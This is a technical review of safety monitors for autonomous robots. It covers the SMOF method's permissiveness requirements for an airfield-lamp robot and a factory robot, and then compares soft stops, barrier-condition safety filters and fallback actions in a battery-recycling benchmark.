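The International Civil Aviation Organization recommends monthly measurements of the light intensity of airfield lamps. People now take these measurements by hand, typically between 1 and 4 a.m., and repeated exposure to the bright lamps can strain their eyes. Sterela's robot is a four-wheel-drive platform with a light sensor on a support that sticks out to its right. It drives along a row of lamps at up to 1.4 m/s with the sensor 15 to 20 cm above them.

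The platform must not drive into anything, and the support must not drive into anything too tall to pass beneath it. Masson counts contact as a collision only if the robot is moving, so the operator may touch a stationary robot.

The first difficulty was that the two laser scanners at the bottom of the platform could detect obstacles but not measure their height. They could not distinguish a lamp, which fits under the support, from a person, who does not. The only safe rule was to keep everything, including lamps, away from the support. The designers therefore added a lidar higher up, on the support itself. If a platform scanner detects an obstacle and the lidar does not, the obstacle is low.

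Knowing which obstacles were lamps did not help as long as the monitor could only stop the robot. A stop has to begin while the obstacle is still some way off. Sterela calculated the real trigger distance for pedestrians walking at 5 km/h, or about 1.4 m/s. The formula for passive safety gives an idea of the size. For a robot that travels at a constant 1.4 m/s, reacts within 0.25 s and brakes at 2 m/s² (the last two values are invented), it requires

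0.49 m + 0.98 m + 0.70 m = 2.17 m

for braking, for the pedestrian's approach during braking, and for the reaction time. Even for an obstacle that never moves, the robot would need 0.84 m. But the light sensor has to pass directly above the lamp, so narrowing the margin could not have solved the problem. When Masson ran the search with the full stop as the only intervention, a safe strategy existed only without the permissiveness requirements. Under it the robot stopped whenever any obstacle came close, and it could never have measured a lamp.

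The monitor needed a way to let the robot stay near a lamp without letting it get nearer. Lamps do not move, so a lamp beside the platform gets closer only if the robot steers towards it. Masson and Sterela's engineers settled on an intervention that restricts the robot's turning to the right. SMOF did not help them invent it, and they needed several rounds of discussion because the intervention had to prevent the collision and Sterela had to be able to build it to a high standard of reliability.

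| Sensors | Interventions | Result for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Two scanners on the platform | Full stop | Safe, but it has to keep away from lamps |
| The same, plus a lidar on the support | Full stop | Safe, but it stops before it reaches a lamp |
| The same, plus a lidar on the support | Full stop and restricted right turns | Safe, and it can measure lamps |

Neither addition was enough alone. The turning restriction works only against stationary obstacles, so the monitor has to detect that the obstacle is low before it can use the restriction.

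With both in place, the search returned a single safe and permissive strategy. Masson's first model covered one obstacle's position and height and whether the robot was moving, and it had 16 warning states. In 14 of them, a tall obstacle is close and the monitor applies the full stop. In the other two, a low obstacle is at the support while the robot is moving, and the monitor restricts right turns. The robot therefore does its measuring in warning states, with the monitor intervening the whole time. Masson had not seen this in earlier cases, where the robot had no reason to stay near a limit and it did not matter if the intervention drove it away.

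The monitor still limits what the robot can do. It cannot determine the height of obstacles ahead of the robot or on its left, so it treats them all as tall, and the robot can work only with lamps on its right. The scanners do not cover the area behind the platform. The robot can also steer with all four wheels and might turn on the spot, so Masson added two invariants that restrict reversing and sharp turns.

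### From 16 warning states to 94

A model with a single point-like obstacle is too simple for a runway, where a long object can be both in front of the robot and beside it, and a person may stand near a lamp. Masson therefore built a second model with five zones around and under the robot, each either empty or occupied. For zones where the robot can detect an obstacle's height, she also distinguished low obstacles from tall ones.

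This model took more work than the first because the physical constraints no longer followed from positions. She had to specify that an obstacle cannot appear under the platform unless a neighbouring zone was occupied just before, and that low obstacles neither appear nor vanish while the robot stands still. The last rule required extra variables to record what was in a zone when the robot stopped.

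The number of warning states rose from 16 to 94. With two interventions, 94 states allow about 4 × 10⁵⁶ strategies before pruning. The variant that returns all the minimal strategies did not finish in a realistic time. The fast variant finished after 4 minutes and returned nothing.

That empty result was wrong. Masson wrote a strategy by hand, based on the results from the smaller model. It triggers a full stop when a tall obstacle is in any zone, and restricts right turns when a low one is in front of the support, beneath it or behind it. NuSMV confirmed that this strategy was safe and universally permissive. The fast variant had missed it because it prunes too aggressively for interventions with a sequential precondition, such as the full stop. In some states the strategy applies both interventions at once. For example, if a person is ahead and a lamp is closer than the stopping distance,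 the robot could hit the lamp while braking, so the monitor also has to prevent it from turning right.

Checking a strategy is far easier than finding one, and the safety proof for the hand-written strategy is as valid as a proof for one found by search. But without a completed search, nobody knows whether another strategy using the same equipment would have restricted the robot less. Someone also had to understand the problem well enough to guess the strategy, and Masson expects that such manual solutions will not be possible for larger models.

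The permissiveness result also depends on the model's assumption that any tall obstacle may move away. After the robot stops, the obstacle can leave, making all states reachable again. The assumption is reasonable for a pedestrian, but the real robot would stand still in front of a post or an abandoned trolley until somebody came, even though AG(EF s) holds for every state s in the model.

### When the rules meet

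Modelling each invariant separately keeps the models small, but the resulting rules all run on one robot and can conflict. Masson gives the example of an autonomous car that has to brake when it is too close to the car in front and accelerate when the car behind is too close. Each rule is sensible by itself, but the two contradict each other in dense traffic.

SMOF's last step is therefore to merge the models. Two models may divide the same quantity differently. On the airport robot, the speed rule divided speed into three classes and the collision rule divided it into two, "stopped" and "moving", so the merged model has four: stopped, moving below the margin, within the margin, and at or above the limit. If any rule triggers an intervention, the merged model applies that intervention in every model that contains it.

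NuSMV detects a plain contradiction by itself, because no next state exists in which the speed both rises and falls. Other conflicts do not show up in such coarse classes. For these, the designer lists the pairs of interventions that must never coincide, and the model checker tests for each pair

AG ¬(intervention 1 ∧ intervention 2)

which means that the two are never active at the same moment.

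Rules that are compatible in this sense can still restrict the robot too much when combined. Suppose a robot in a corner can get out by turning left or right. If one rule blocks the left turn and another blocks the right, each rule alone leaves a way out, but together they trap the robot. SMOF therefore checks permissiveness again on the merged model.

The four strategies for the airport robot passed these checks. On the KUKA robot, Machin and colleagues merged the rule for an extended arm with the one for boxes on the base, and found that every pair of interventions could occur together. An expert then had to judge whether the pairs were harmless. Locking the arm while braking, for example, is harmless. *Safe-ROS* (2025) stops short of this step. It presents an independent safety system for robots and tests it on a nuclear inspection robot with a single requirement, to stop when too close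 to an obstacle. It acknowledges that its claims about the safety of the whole system are limited without guarantees about how the parts combine.

### How far to trust the two cases

All these results assume that the monitor's sensors are perfect. In the lamp case, the monitor classifies an obstacle as low when the lidar on the support detects nothing. But a lidar that has failed silently also detects nothing, and a working one might miss somebody lying on the ground because its beam passes over them. In either case the monitor would classify a person as a lamp and only restrict right turns, whereas the cruder monitor without the lidar would have stopped the robot. Adding the lidar restored the robot's function but also introduced a new way for the monitor to fail, which the proof does not cover. A self-test or a second lidar could reduce the risk, but both are outside the model.

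Other designs make some allowance for bad readings. Masson describes a monitor by Woodman and colleagues that also intervenes when its observations become too uncertain, and one by Casimiro and colleagues that can adjust its safety distances when a distance sensor is faulty. The airport robot would lose some working time with either, because doubtful readings would lead to more stops or wider margins. Two of SMOF's developers, Guiochet and Waeselynck, later co-authored a survey with Ferreira and colleagues of monitors that check machine-learned perception.

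The two cases show that the method can produce verified rules for industrial designs and reveal a missing sensor or intervention while the design can still be changed. They are weaker evidence that other engineers would get the same benefit, because the people who chose the invariants, divided up the variables and judged the results had also developed the method. For the KUKA robot's arm, Machin and colleagues report that the tool found the strategy they had already found by looking at a diagram. This is some evidence that the tool works correctly, but it does not show that the tool does better than a careful engineer.

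Masson is open about the failures, which makes her account more credible. Of the six invariants she discusses in detail, four had no satisfactory strategy under the initial requirements: the lamp collision, the prohibited area, the extended arm and the tilted box. This suggests that a first attempt often fails, and that much of the value comes from the changes designers make afterwards. Four in six is not a failure rate, however, because she selected the extended arm and the tilted box from the seven KUKA invariants.

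The results are also models and rules rather than records of work done, so Sterela cannot use them to determine how many lamps the robot would measure in a night or how often it would stop for a harmless obstacle.

Independent use would be the best test of the method. The livestock-feeding robot does not provide one, because it too came from an industrial partner of LAAS-CNRS, the company Kuhn. Anyone can try the tool, which is on LAAS-CNRS's *Download* page under a permissive open-source licence. Other groups know the work, although citing it does not test it. *Risk Structures* (2019) lists the main SMOF paper among its references, and *SOTER* (2018) cites the one on tuning permissiveness.

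Better support for the general approach comes from researchers who built something similar. In *Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots*, Gleirscher and Calinescu (2020) also start from a risk analysis, generate a range of feasible safety controllers, verify them formally and select among them by optimality criteria. Their controller can move a manufacturing process into a safe state and sometimes return it to a state from which it can resume the original task. In *Safety Controller Synthesis for a Mobile Manufacturing Cobot*, Stefanakos, Calinescu and Douthwaite (2022) used probabilistic model checking to produce such a controller for a mobile robot that works beside a human operator in a prototype manufacturing cell. Calinescu took part in both studies, so here too developers were testing their own method, but they worked outside LAAS-CNRS and used different tools.

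## Giving up functions deliberately when no strategy keeps them all

When SMOF finds no strategy for an invariant, the designer learns only that none exists. The cause is often the permissiveness requirement, which LAAS-CNRS describes as very demanding. By default, every non-catastrophic state has to stay reachable from every other. The designer can give the monitor better equipment, as Masson and Sterela's engineers did for the runway lamps, or let the monitor take away some of the robot's functions. *Tuning permissiveness of active safety monitors for autonomous systems* presents a method for choosing what to give up. In her thesis, Masson combines this method with a diagnosis tool that lists what the robot would lose under a given strategy.

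### Finding out what a strategy takes away

SMOF already had two cruder remedies. The designer could weaken the requirement for all states at once, from AG(EF s) to EF s, or remove it and search for safety alone. Either may produce a strategy, but the designer then does not know which functions the robot has lost. A search for safety alone would accept both a monitor that cuts off one useless range of speeds and one that immobilises the robot permanently.

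The diagnosis tool starts from a strategy that is safe but not permissive. (If even the search for safety alone finds nothing, the designer has to change the sensors, the interventions or the invariant.) It then uses the model checker NuSMV to sort the losses:

1. For every non-catastrophic state s, it checks EF s. If the formula is false, the robot can never reach s from its starting state.
2. For every other non-catastrophic state, it checks AG(EF s). If this is false, the robot can reach s at first but may lose it after an intervention.
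3. For every state that failed either check, it goes through the warning states and the interventions that the strategy applies there, and finds the pairs from which the robot can no longer reach s.

For a warning state w and an intervention i, the formula in the third step is

EF(w ∧ i) ⇒ EF(w ∧ i ∧ EX(EF s))

where "∧" stands for "and", "⇒" for "implies" and X for "at the next step". In words: if the robot can get into w with i active, then there is a way of doing so after which, at least one step later, it can reach s. The extra step matters when s and w are the same state. A robot that is moving when the monitor stops it is already in the state "moving", so without the X the formula would hold even if the robot could never move again.

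The raw results are long lists of states, so Masson passes them to z3, a program that simplifies logical formulas. For the airport robot with brakes as its only intervention, the tool found 89 states that could not be reached from at least one other state. The short list of states the robot could never reach was more useful, because these were the states in which it moves with a lamp under its sensor, as its job requires. Masson had needed several rounds of modelling by hand to establish that the robot needed another intervention, and she believes the tool would have spared her this work.

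The tool examines one strategy at a time. A search that requires only safety can return a great many strategies, and Masson leaves open how to choose the one most worth diagnosing.

### Naming the functions to keep

The diagnosis often shows that the robot has lost something it never needed. The delivery robot from the first section has a limit of 2.0 m/s, brakes at 1.7 m/s and cruises at 1.2 m/s. SMOF's default requirement would reject any monitor that made speeds between 1.7 and 2.0 m/s unreachable, although the robot doesn't need them. Exempting all warning states from the requirement would solve this case, but a monitor could then stop the airport robot from taking measurements, which it does in warning states. Masson concludes that no general definition of permissiveness suits every robot, so the designer has to state what the robot is for.

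In the new method, a functionality is a set of states, which the designer describes by a condition called req. For the delivery robot's "cruise" functionality, req would be "speed of at least 1.2 m/s". SMOF turns it into

AG(EF req)

which means that, wherever the robot has got to, it can still reach at least one state that satisfies the condition. The monitor may cut off the other states in the set. The designer writes such a condition for each functionality that involves the quantities in the invariant and can ignore the rest.

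The safety rule and the functionality usually divide the same quantity into different ranges, so the designer merges the two divisions, as when merging the models of different invariants. For the delivery robot, this gives four speed classes: below 1.2 m/s, 1.2 to 1.7 m/s, 1.7 to 2.0 m/s, and 2.0 m/s or more. A monitor that keeps the 1.2 to 1.7 m/s class reachable satisfies "cruise", even if it blocks the faster classes.

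If each listed functionality includes at least one non-catastrophic state, any strategy that meets the default requirement also meets the requirement based on the list. Replacing the default with a list of functionalities can therefore add strategies to the search results but not remove any.

Guaranteeing two abilities separately doesn't guarantee that the robot can use them at the same time. AG(EF cruising) and AG(EF arm extended) can both be true even if the robot can never cruise with its arm extended. If the robot has to work while it drives, the designer needs to add a separate entry for "manipulation while moving".

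### Three ways of asking for less

A safe strategy that preserves every functionality on the list may not exist. Masson proposes three restrictions that the designer can apply to one functionality without changing the others.

The mildest restriction is to replace the requirement req with a broader condition req′ that is easier to satisfy, for example by changing "at least 1.2 m/s" to "at least 0.6 m/s". The robot can still perform every function on the list, but some take longer. The designer then has to redraw the functionality's speed classes and merge them again with those of the safety rule.

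A more drastic step is to accept that the robot may lose the functionality after an intervention, which weakens the requirement from AG(EF req) to EF req. For example, an emergency stop might immobilise the platform until someone restarts it, but the arm must still be able to handle objects.

The last resort is to drop the functionality by deleting its formula. If the search succeeds only without "manipulation while moving", that functionality is incompatible with the required level of safety on the current equipment. The designer can then go back to the hazard analysis and change the robot or its operating rules.

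To apply either of the two more drastic restrictions, the designer only has to change the number next to the function's name in a settings file. The number is 0 for full protection, 1 if the robot may lose the function after an intervention, and 2 if the function is no longer required.

Moving slowly can be a bigger sacrifice than risking an irreversible stop. AG(EF req) implies both AG(EF req′) and EF req, but neither of these implies the other, so logic does not rank them. Suppose the delivery robot would need no irreversible stops if it drove at 0.6 m/s. A 100-metre trip would then take about 167 seconds instead of 83. If an operator needs 20 minutes to reach and restart a stopped robot, one stop loses as much time as driving slowly on about 14 trips. An owner who expects fewer than one stop per 14 trips would therefore lose less time by accepting the stops, but the formulas contain no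 information about how often stops will happen.

### The prohibited zone: an irreversible stop at the boundary

The airport robot and the factory robot both have areas they must not enter. On the airport robot, Masson's monitor calculates the distance to such an area from the robot's location and a stored map. It classifies the robot as "far", "close" or "inside", and as moving or stopped. The four states in which the robot is outside the area are acceptable. The only intervention is a full stop.

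Stopping the robot as soon as it gets close is safe, but it leaves the robot inside the margin, where the monitor cannot let it move again. A full stop is guaranteed to work only if the robot has just crossed from "far" to "close". If it set off again from inside the margin, it might have less than its stopping distance left.

The diagnosis shows that the robot can reach all four states from its starting point, so every EF formula is true. After the full stop, it can no longer reach three of them, and the only state it can always reach is standing still near the boundary. The simplified output lists no path from "close, with the full stop active" to "far" or to "close and moving".

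Masson then required two functionalities, "move" and "stop". The search found no strategy, because AG(EF move) is false once the monitor has intervened. With no other intervention available, she weakened the requirement for "move" to EF move and kept the full requirement for "stop". The search then found one strategy, which again stops the robot near the boundary. An operator has to take the robot back to a permitted area before it can continue.

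SMOF had already found this strategy when Masson weakened the requirement for all states at once, so the new method did not improve the robot. It did give the designer a precise statement of the strategy's drawback, which is that the robot can lose the ability to move and someone has to be available to restore it.

Masson argues that the loss of function is reasonable, because a controller that brings the robot so close to a prohibited zone may well be malfunctioning. Her argument is convincing if the robot's normal routes stay well away from the boundary. It is weaker if the robot has to work beside the zone or if uncertainty about its location makes the margin wide, since a working controller might then trigger the stop too. Blocking only movement towards the zone would let the robot drive away by itself, but Sterela would have to build this intervention to the same reliability standard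 as the full stop.

### The extended arm: one intervention instead of two

The factory robot must not have its arm extended while its platform moves faster than a maximum speed. The monitor distinguishes three classes of speed (low, within the margin, and above the maximum) and two positions of the arm, which makes six states. Only one state is catastrophic, in which the speed is above the maximum and the arm is extended.

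A monitor that can only apply the brakes must brake whenever the speed enters the margin, even if the arm is folded. Otherwise the robot might speed up and extend its arm in the same step. This strategy is safe, but it prevents the robot from exceeding the maximum speed with its arm folded, which the invariant allows. The strategy therefore fails SMOF's default requirement.

The original remedy was a second intervention, which blocks the arm from extending. With both interventions available, the search found a single minimal strategy. The monitor brakes if the arm is extended when the speed enters the margin, and it blocks the arm if the arm is folded and the speed is within the margin or higher. All five acceptable states stay reachable, but the manufacturer has to provide a reliable way to block the arm. Masson points out that this can be expensive, since it may require a new actuator or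 new, highly reliable software.

Masson then listed what the robot needs to do in this respect: drive at cruising speed, drive slowly or stop, fold its arm, and extend it. None of these requires driving above the maximum speed. The search now returned both the earlier strategy and the one that uses only the brakes. Masson sees an advantage in the simpler strategy besides the saving on equipment. The monitor never interferes with the arm, so the robot can keep handling objects after the brakes come on.

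Whether the factory can do without the arm-blocking intervention depends on how fast the owner wants the robot to drive. Suppose the maximum speed with the arm extended is 1.0 m/s and the robot cruises at 0.7 m/s, so a 70-metre trip takes 100 seconds. If the owner later wants to halve that time by driving at 1.4 m/s with the arm folded, the brakes-only monitor will prevent it. The state that Masson could ignore would then be essential, and the factory would need the arm-blocking intervention.

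### The tilted box: three different remedies

The factory robot carries open-topped boxes, and parts may fall out if it tilts a box beyond a maximum angle. In the first design, the monitor could stop the arm from rotating but could not control the gripper. No strategy was safe, even without any permissiveness requirement, because the robot could tilt its empty gripper too far and then close it on a box.

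The researchers who designed the monitor first weakened the safety rule. Their industrial partner advised that parts falling in the storage area were not very dangerous because they would fall from a low height, so the new rule forbids tilting a box too far only outside that area. The robot keeps all its functions and needs no new actuator, but people in the storage area are no longer protected from falling parts. Masson regards such changes as a matter for experts and does not try to automate them.

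The compromise is unnecessary if the monitor can lock the gripper to prevent it from closing. The monitor can then stop the arm from rotating further when the gripper holds a box, and keep the gripper from closing on a box when the arm is already tilted. In Masson's main model of the problem, the search returned only this strategy, which met the default permissiveness requirement.

Another model with the same two interventions also included the distance between the gripper's fingers, divided into three classes. The search found safe strategies, but none met the default requirement of keeping every state reachable. When Masson required only the function that mattered, carrying a box at a low angle, the search found a strategy that again combined the arm brake with the gripper lock.

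| Remedy | Rule against tilting | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Allow tilting in the storage area | Weaker | Parts may fall on whatever is below |
| Lock the gripper | Unchanged | An additional reliable intervention |
| Lock the gripper and require only carrying at a low angle | Unchanged | The same intervention, and some states may become unreachable |

The default requirement is hard to interpret because whether it can be met may depend on how detailed the model is. The simpler of the two models combines three classes of angle with three gripper positions, which gives 9 combinations. The more detailed one has 18, before the designer removes any that are physically impossible. The monitor must keep each additional state reachable, so a designer who describes the same robot in more detail may find that no strategy exists where one did before. A list of functionalities does not grow with the detail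 of the model, because the robot still has the same job.

Masson also examined whether a program could propose the missing intervention. For each warning state, her method starts from an ideal intervention that blocks only the step to the catastrophe. Such an intervention would usually have to control several quantities precisely at once, so the method splits it into simpler interventions that each affect one quantity. The designer then removes any that can't be built and adds preconditions, such as the time the arm needs to stop.

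She applied the method to the box by hand, as if the monitor had no interventions. It produced four candidates, and SMOF used them to find eight safe and permissive strategies. After she added the arm's inertia, two strategies were left. One was the combination of arm brake and gripper lock. The other opens the gripper when the angle gets close to the limit, which drops the box.

Dropping the box satisfies the invariant, since the gripper no longer holds a tilted box. It also satisfies the permissiveness requirement, because the robot can always pick up another box. Masson expects that a separate invariant against dropping boxes would expose the conflict when the designer merges the models. Without that invariant, only a person reading the strategy would notice the problem.

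### What a list of functionalities can and cannot settle

Like AG(EF s), the formula AG(EF req) does not measure lost time, how often the monitor interrupts a task, or how likely the robot is to recover. Masson acknowledges much of this. Her method assigns no penalties to interventions, so it cannot rank a soft brake, after which the robot drives on, above an emergency brake that requires an operator. It also assumes that interventions always work, and it gives no functionality priority over another. As future work, she proposes searching for the safe strategy with the lowest penalty, which would bring the method closer to the penalty-based measures of permissiveness.

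Restricting several functionalities can also leave a robot unable to combine them, which is easy to miss. Suppose a designer reduces both "move" and "manipulate" to EF. There may be one future in which the robot moves and another in which it manipulates something, but none in which it does both. Both formulas would be true, yet the robot could not fetch an object and put it down elsewhere. The designer would have to require the sequence explicitly, as in EF(move ∧ EF manipulate), which goes beyond Masson's template.

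A more serious objection is that the result depends on someone having listed the right functionalities. The default requirement is too strict, but it covers every state, and when no strategy satisfies it, the designer has to investigate. If the designer forgets a functionality, the search may return a monitor that rules that functionality out, and nothing in the output would reveal the omission. Masson leaves open how to identify the relevant functionalities, but suggests deriving them from models of the robot's tasks, much as HAZOP-UML derives hazards from diagrams of the robot's mission.

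The evidence that the method helps in practice is limited. *Tuning permissiveness of active safety monitors for autonomous systems* defines functionalities for every model of the invariants studied on the factory robot, but only the three cases above gave different results from the default requirement. In those cases, each search took less than half a second on an ordinary laptop processor, but the models were small. The researchers chose the functionalities themselves, from the robot's specifications.

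Even so, a list of functionalities is clearly better than weakening the requirement for every state. An owner who learns that the robot "satisfies simple permissiveness" can do little with that. If the list shows that the robot will always be able to stop but may lose the ability to move near a prohibited zone, the owner can arrange for an operator to be on call. The diagnosis also links the loss to a particular intervention in a particular warning state, so an engineer who wants to restore the function knows where to start. For every functionality the designer has not restricted, the model checker has proved that no intervention makes it permanently unreachable in the model.

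The designer can also make restrictions depend on what the robot is doing. *Online Safety Monitoring Using Safety Modes*, an earlier approach to robots with several functions, bases safety modes on the robot's tasks and gives each mode its own permissiveness vector. A robot might then have to keep its arm folded while it travels but not while it loads a shelf. The robot loses less functionality this way than under a single rule for all tasks, as long as the monitor can reliably detect which task the robot is performing.

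### A soft stop before a hard one

An intervention that preserves the robot's functions often cannot be guaranteed to work. Planning a new path around an obstacle lets the robot carry on, but the planner may find no path. An emergency stop is far more dependable but may end the mission. Masson suggests that the monitor first try the intervention that preserves functions and fall back on the guaranteed one if that fails.

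She and researchers at KTH, a technical university in Stockholm, explored this idea for self-driving vehicles. *Safe Stop Trajectory Planning for Highly Automated Vehicles* (Svensson, Masson and colleagues, 2018) considers how a vehicle that cannot continue normally should come to rest, preferably outside the lanes in use. A computer can solve this exactly as an optimisation problem, but not fast enough while the vehicle is driving. Masson describes a planner that instead selects from trajectories computed in advance. If none is suitable, the vehicle slows down, which makes it more likely that the planner will find one. If there is still no safe trajectory, the vehicle makes an emergency stop, which may leave it standing in traffic.

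A soft stop needs room of its own. Take the robot from the stopping rule, which drives at 2 m/s, reacts within 0.25 s and needs 1.5 m to stop with brakes that provide 2 m/s². If the soft stop decelerates at only 1 m/s², it needs

0.5 m + 2 m = 2.5 m

and the robot should start about 0.1 m earlier, or it will trigger the hard stop in the last moments of the soft one. The monitor therefore requests a soft stop when the clear distance falls to 2.6 m. If the robot does not slow down, the monitor applies the hard stop at 1.5 m. The robot now has to slow down for obstacles between 1.5 and 2.6 m away that it could previously have ignored. In return, it avoids most of the stops after which it would have to wait for an operator.

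The number it avoids depends on what carries out the soft stop. Masson notes that functions such as trajectory planning usually run on the main control computer because it has the necessary processing power. That computer is too complex to verify fully, and a fault in it can also disable the soft stop. Svensson and colleagues require the function that stops the vehicle safely to have high integrity. That requirement is hard to meet with a planner that shares a computer with the main controller.

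Suppose a robot comes too close to an obstacle 100 times a year, 90 times because a person steps in front of it and 10 times because its main controller is faulty. If the soft stop works in 95 per cent of cases regardless of the cause, the robot makes 5 hard stops a year. But if the soft stop runs on the main controller and always fails when that controller is faulty, all 10 faults lead to hard stops, as do 4.5 of the other 90 cases. That makes 14.5 hard stops a year, nearly three times as many. Tests with a working controller would not reveal the difference, because the soft stop would succeed 95 per cent of the time in both designs.

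These failures do not affect safety as long as the hard stop is independent and its threshold is unchanged. But a designer might dangerously rely on the soft stop to justify a smaller margin. Suppose the monitor triggered the hard stop only when the obstacle was 1 m away, because the designer assumed the robot would already have slowed down. If the soft stop failed, the robot would still be approaching at 2 m/s. It would travel 0.5 m before the brakes engaged, brake over the remaining 0.5 m and hit the obstacle at about 1.4 m/s.

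SMOF cannot yet show the benefit of a soft stop. Because a soft stop may fail, there is still at least one possible future in which the robot has to make an irreversible hard stop, so AG(EF move) is false whether or not the soft stop is available. Masson notes that a probabilistic model checker could account for the chance that the soft stop succeeds. The designer would have to supply that probability, and if the soft stop runs on the main controller, the probability depends on how often the controller itself is at fault.

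A monitor can also avoid unnecessary shutdowns by adjusting its safety limits to what the vehicle is doing. *Ride-through for Autonomous Vehicles* (Kane and Koopman, 2013) does this with state machines, so that the monitor tolerates the brief fluctuations expected from a working control system. In tests on an autonomous utility vehicle, the monitor detected speed violations better and stopped the vehicle in a shorter distance, without causing more false-alarm shutdowns. Such a monitor has to determine the vehicle's state independently of the main controller, because a faulty controller could report the wrong state and cause the monitor to apply a limit that was too loose.

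## Benchmark tests of what different interventions cost

Masson's method shows which functions a robot keeps, but not how many tasks it completes or how often the monitor interrupts it. Researchers measure both in benchmark tests by running the same robot on the same tasks with different monitors, usually in simulation. Most of these monitors are safety filters, which check each command from the main controller and alter or replace only the unsafe ones.

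### How quickly a robot may use up its safety distance

Many filters rely on a barrier condition. Let h be the distance that separates the robot from violating an invariant, such as its distance to a wall. The condition is

ḣ ≥ −αh

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is a number, measured per second, that the designer chooses. In words, the safety distance may shrink no faster than αh. A robot far from the wall may approach it quickly, a robot close to it has to approach slowly, and at h = 0 it may not approach at all.

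A robot that sets its speed directly and drives straight at a wall 1 m away may drive at up to 0.5 m/s with α = 0.5 and up to 2 m/s with α = 2. Halfway to the wall, these limits have fallen to 0.25 and 1 m/s. A robot that always drives at its limit gets ever closer to the wall without reaching it, so both settings are safe in this model. However, it takes 4.6 s to get within 10 cm of the wall with α = 0.5, compared with 1.2 s with α = 2.

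If a command breaks the condition, the filter can replace it with the closest command that satisfies it. *Model-Free Safety-Critical Control for Robotic Systems* (Molnar, Cosner and colleagues, 2021) gives the formula for a robot near a round obstacle. The filter removes only the excess speed towards the obstacle. If α is 0.5, the robot is 1 m from the obstacle, and the main controller commands 0.8 m/s towards it and 0.6 m/s sideways, the filter cuts the 0.8 to 0.5 and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. Like the minimal-deviation shields for digital circuits, it changes the command as little as possible at each moment.

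Real robots cannot change speed instantly. The robot from the stopping rule needs 1.5 m to stop from 2 m/s. With α = 2, the filter would let it drive at that speed only 1 m from the wall, so it would crash. From 0.5 m/s, it needs less than 0.2 m to stop.

Molnar and colleagues prove that the filter stays safe if α is smaller than the rate at which the robot corrects errors in its speed, provided that it starts with a small enough error for its distance from the obstacle. They illustrate the danger of a large α with a simulated robot that has inertia. It avoided the obstacles with α = 0.1 and 0.2 but not with 0.5 and 1, although its speed controller corrects errors at a rate of 1 per second. The theorem requires the error to die away at that rate even while the permitted speed is changing, and a simple speed controller lags behind such changes. For a robot heading straight for an obstacle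 with the filter active throughout, the lag leads to

ḧ + ḣ + αh = 0

which is the equation of a damped spring. Its solution swings past zero when α is greater than 0.25, and this fits all four simulations. Molnar and colleagues advise designers to increase α gradually from zero, and they used the method successfully on a real drone and a four-legged robot.

Shen, Kim and Sloth (2025), in *Towards Data-Driven Model-Free Safety-Critical Control*, replaced this trial and error with an estimate from data. They recorded how the built-in speed controller of a UR5e, a commercial robot arm, responded to commands for two of its joints, and trained a neural network on the recordings. The estimated correction rate was 5 per second. They then told the arm to move through forbidden combinations of joint angles. The filter kept it out with α set to 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, but the arm entered the forbidden region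 with α at 10, 20, 30 and 50. The smallest value of h was 0.0885 with α = 0.5, the most cautious setting, and 0.007 with α = 4, so the arm stayed about 13 times as far from the limit at the lower setting. These values describe distances between joint angles, not metres.

The test shows on real hardware that α controls how much room the filter wastes, but it does not show that safety ends at 5, because Shen and colleagues tried no values between 4 and 10 and gave only the four smaller values an extra allowance for errors in the estimate. The allowance adds 0.0274/α to the distance the arm must keep. At α = 4 that is 0.00685, nearly all of the 0.007 that remained.

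### A battery that the robot must not short-circuit

When a filter rejects a command, the robot needs a fallback action to take instead. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared four fallback actions in simulation. The results suggest that the smallest intervention is not always the best.

A metal object can short-circuit a charged battery if it comes close to both terminals at once, but it is harmless near only one. In the simulation, a robot arm picks up an object that represents the metal one and carries it past a battery module. The main controller is OpenVLA, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Cao and colleagues used a version that was already trained for such tasks and ready to deploy, and they did not modify it.

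A run counted as hazardous if the object came within 20 mm of both terminals at once. In the main test, the terminals were 50 mm apart, between the pick-up and put-down points and at the height where the arm carries objects. Each setting had 192 runs with matched starting conditions. Without a filter, the robot completed 44.8 per cent of its tasks, and 26.9 per cent of the runs were hazardous.

The filter predicts where the object will be over the next three control steps and rejects the command if the prediction breaks a rule. Cao and colleagues tried three rules. The joint rule forbids the object from being within a margin of both terminals at once, and the keep-out rule forbids it from being within the margin of either. The third rule combines these, with a smaller margin for each terminal than for the pair.

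At equal margins, the joint rule is more permissive because it forbids only the overlap of two zones that the keep-out rule forbids entirely. Cao and colleagues checked the rules against unfiltered runs in other layouts and found that, with a 20 mm margin, the joint rule would have rejected 0.2 per cent of the steps and the keep-out rule 10.9 per cent. But the robot did not complete more tasks under the joint rule when that rule had a 20 mm margin, the keep-out rule had a 10 mm margin, and the arm retreated after each rejection. Both rules left 1.6 per cent of runs hazardous, and the robot completed 42.7 per cent of its tasks under the joint rule and 44.3 per cent under the keep-out rule. On these paths, an object that approaches both terminals approaches one of them first, so a small keep-out zone around each terminal catches the same dangerous runs.

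Comparing the two rules at a single margin would have exaggerated the keep-out rule's advantage. With a 5 mm margin for both, 31.2 per cent of runs were hazardous under the joint rule and 8.0 per cent under the keep-out rule, but most of that difference comes from the choice of margin.

### Holding, retreating and correcting

The four fallback actions differ in how much of the original command they preserve. Holding cancels the commanded movement. Retreating moves the object in whichever permitted direction gains the most clearance. Barrier projection searches for the command closest to the original that satisfies a step-by-step version of the barrier condition. Sampled search checks a list of alternatives, starting with those most like the original command, and takes the first that the rule permits. The table gives the results for the joint rule with a margin of 20 mm.

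| Fallback action | Tasks completed | Hazardous runs | Steps with an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 44.8% | 26.9% | none |
| Holding | 14.6% | 3.6% | 20.6% |
| Retreating | 42.7% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Barrier projection | 46.9% | 14.1% | 1.7% |
| Sampled search | 50.0% | 21.9% | 3.5% |

When the filter rejected a command, holding still was no safer than retreating, and the robot completed only a third as many tasks. The filter also intervened ten times as often when the robot held still, which suggests that the main controller kept repeating rejected commands. The controller is likely to do this because its camera image barely changes when the arm holds still, whereas retreating changes the situation.

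Barrier projection and sampled search left far more runs hazardous than retreating did, and the differences in completed tasks were not statistically significant. Cao and colleagues attribute the extra hazard to small corrections that keep the object near the edge of the forbidden region, where the next command may push it in. Under the combined rule, when they let barrier projection use up 90 per cent of the remaining clearance in one step instead of 50, the share of hazardous runs rose from 10.9 to 17.7 per cent.

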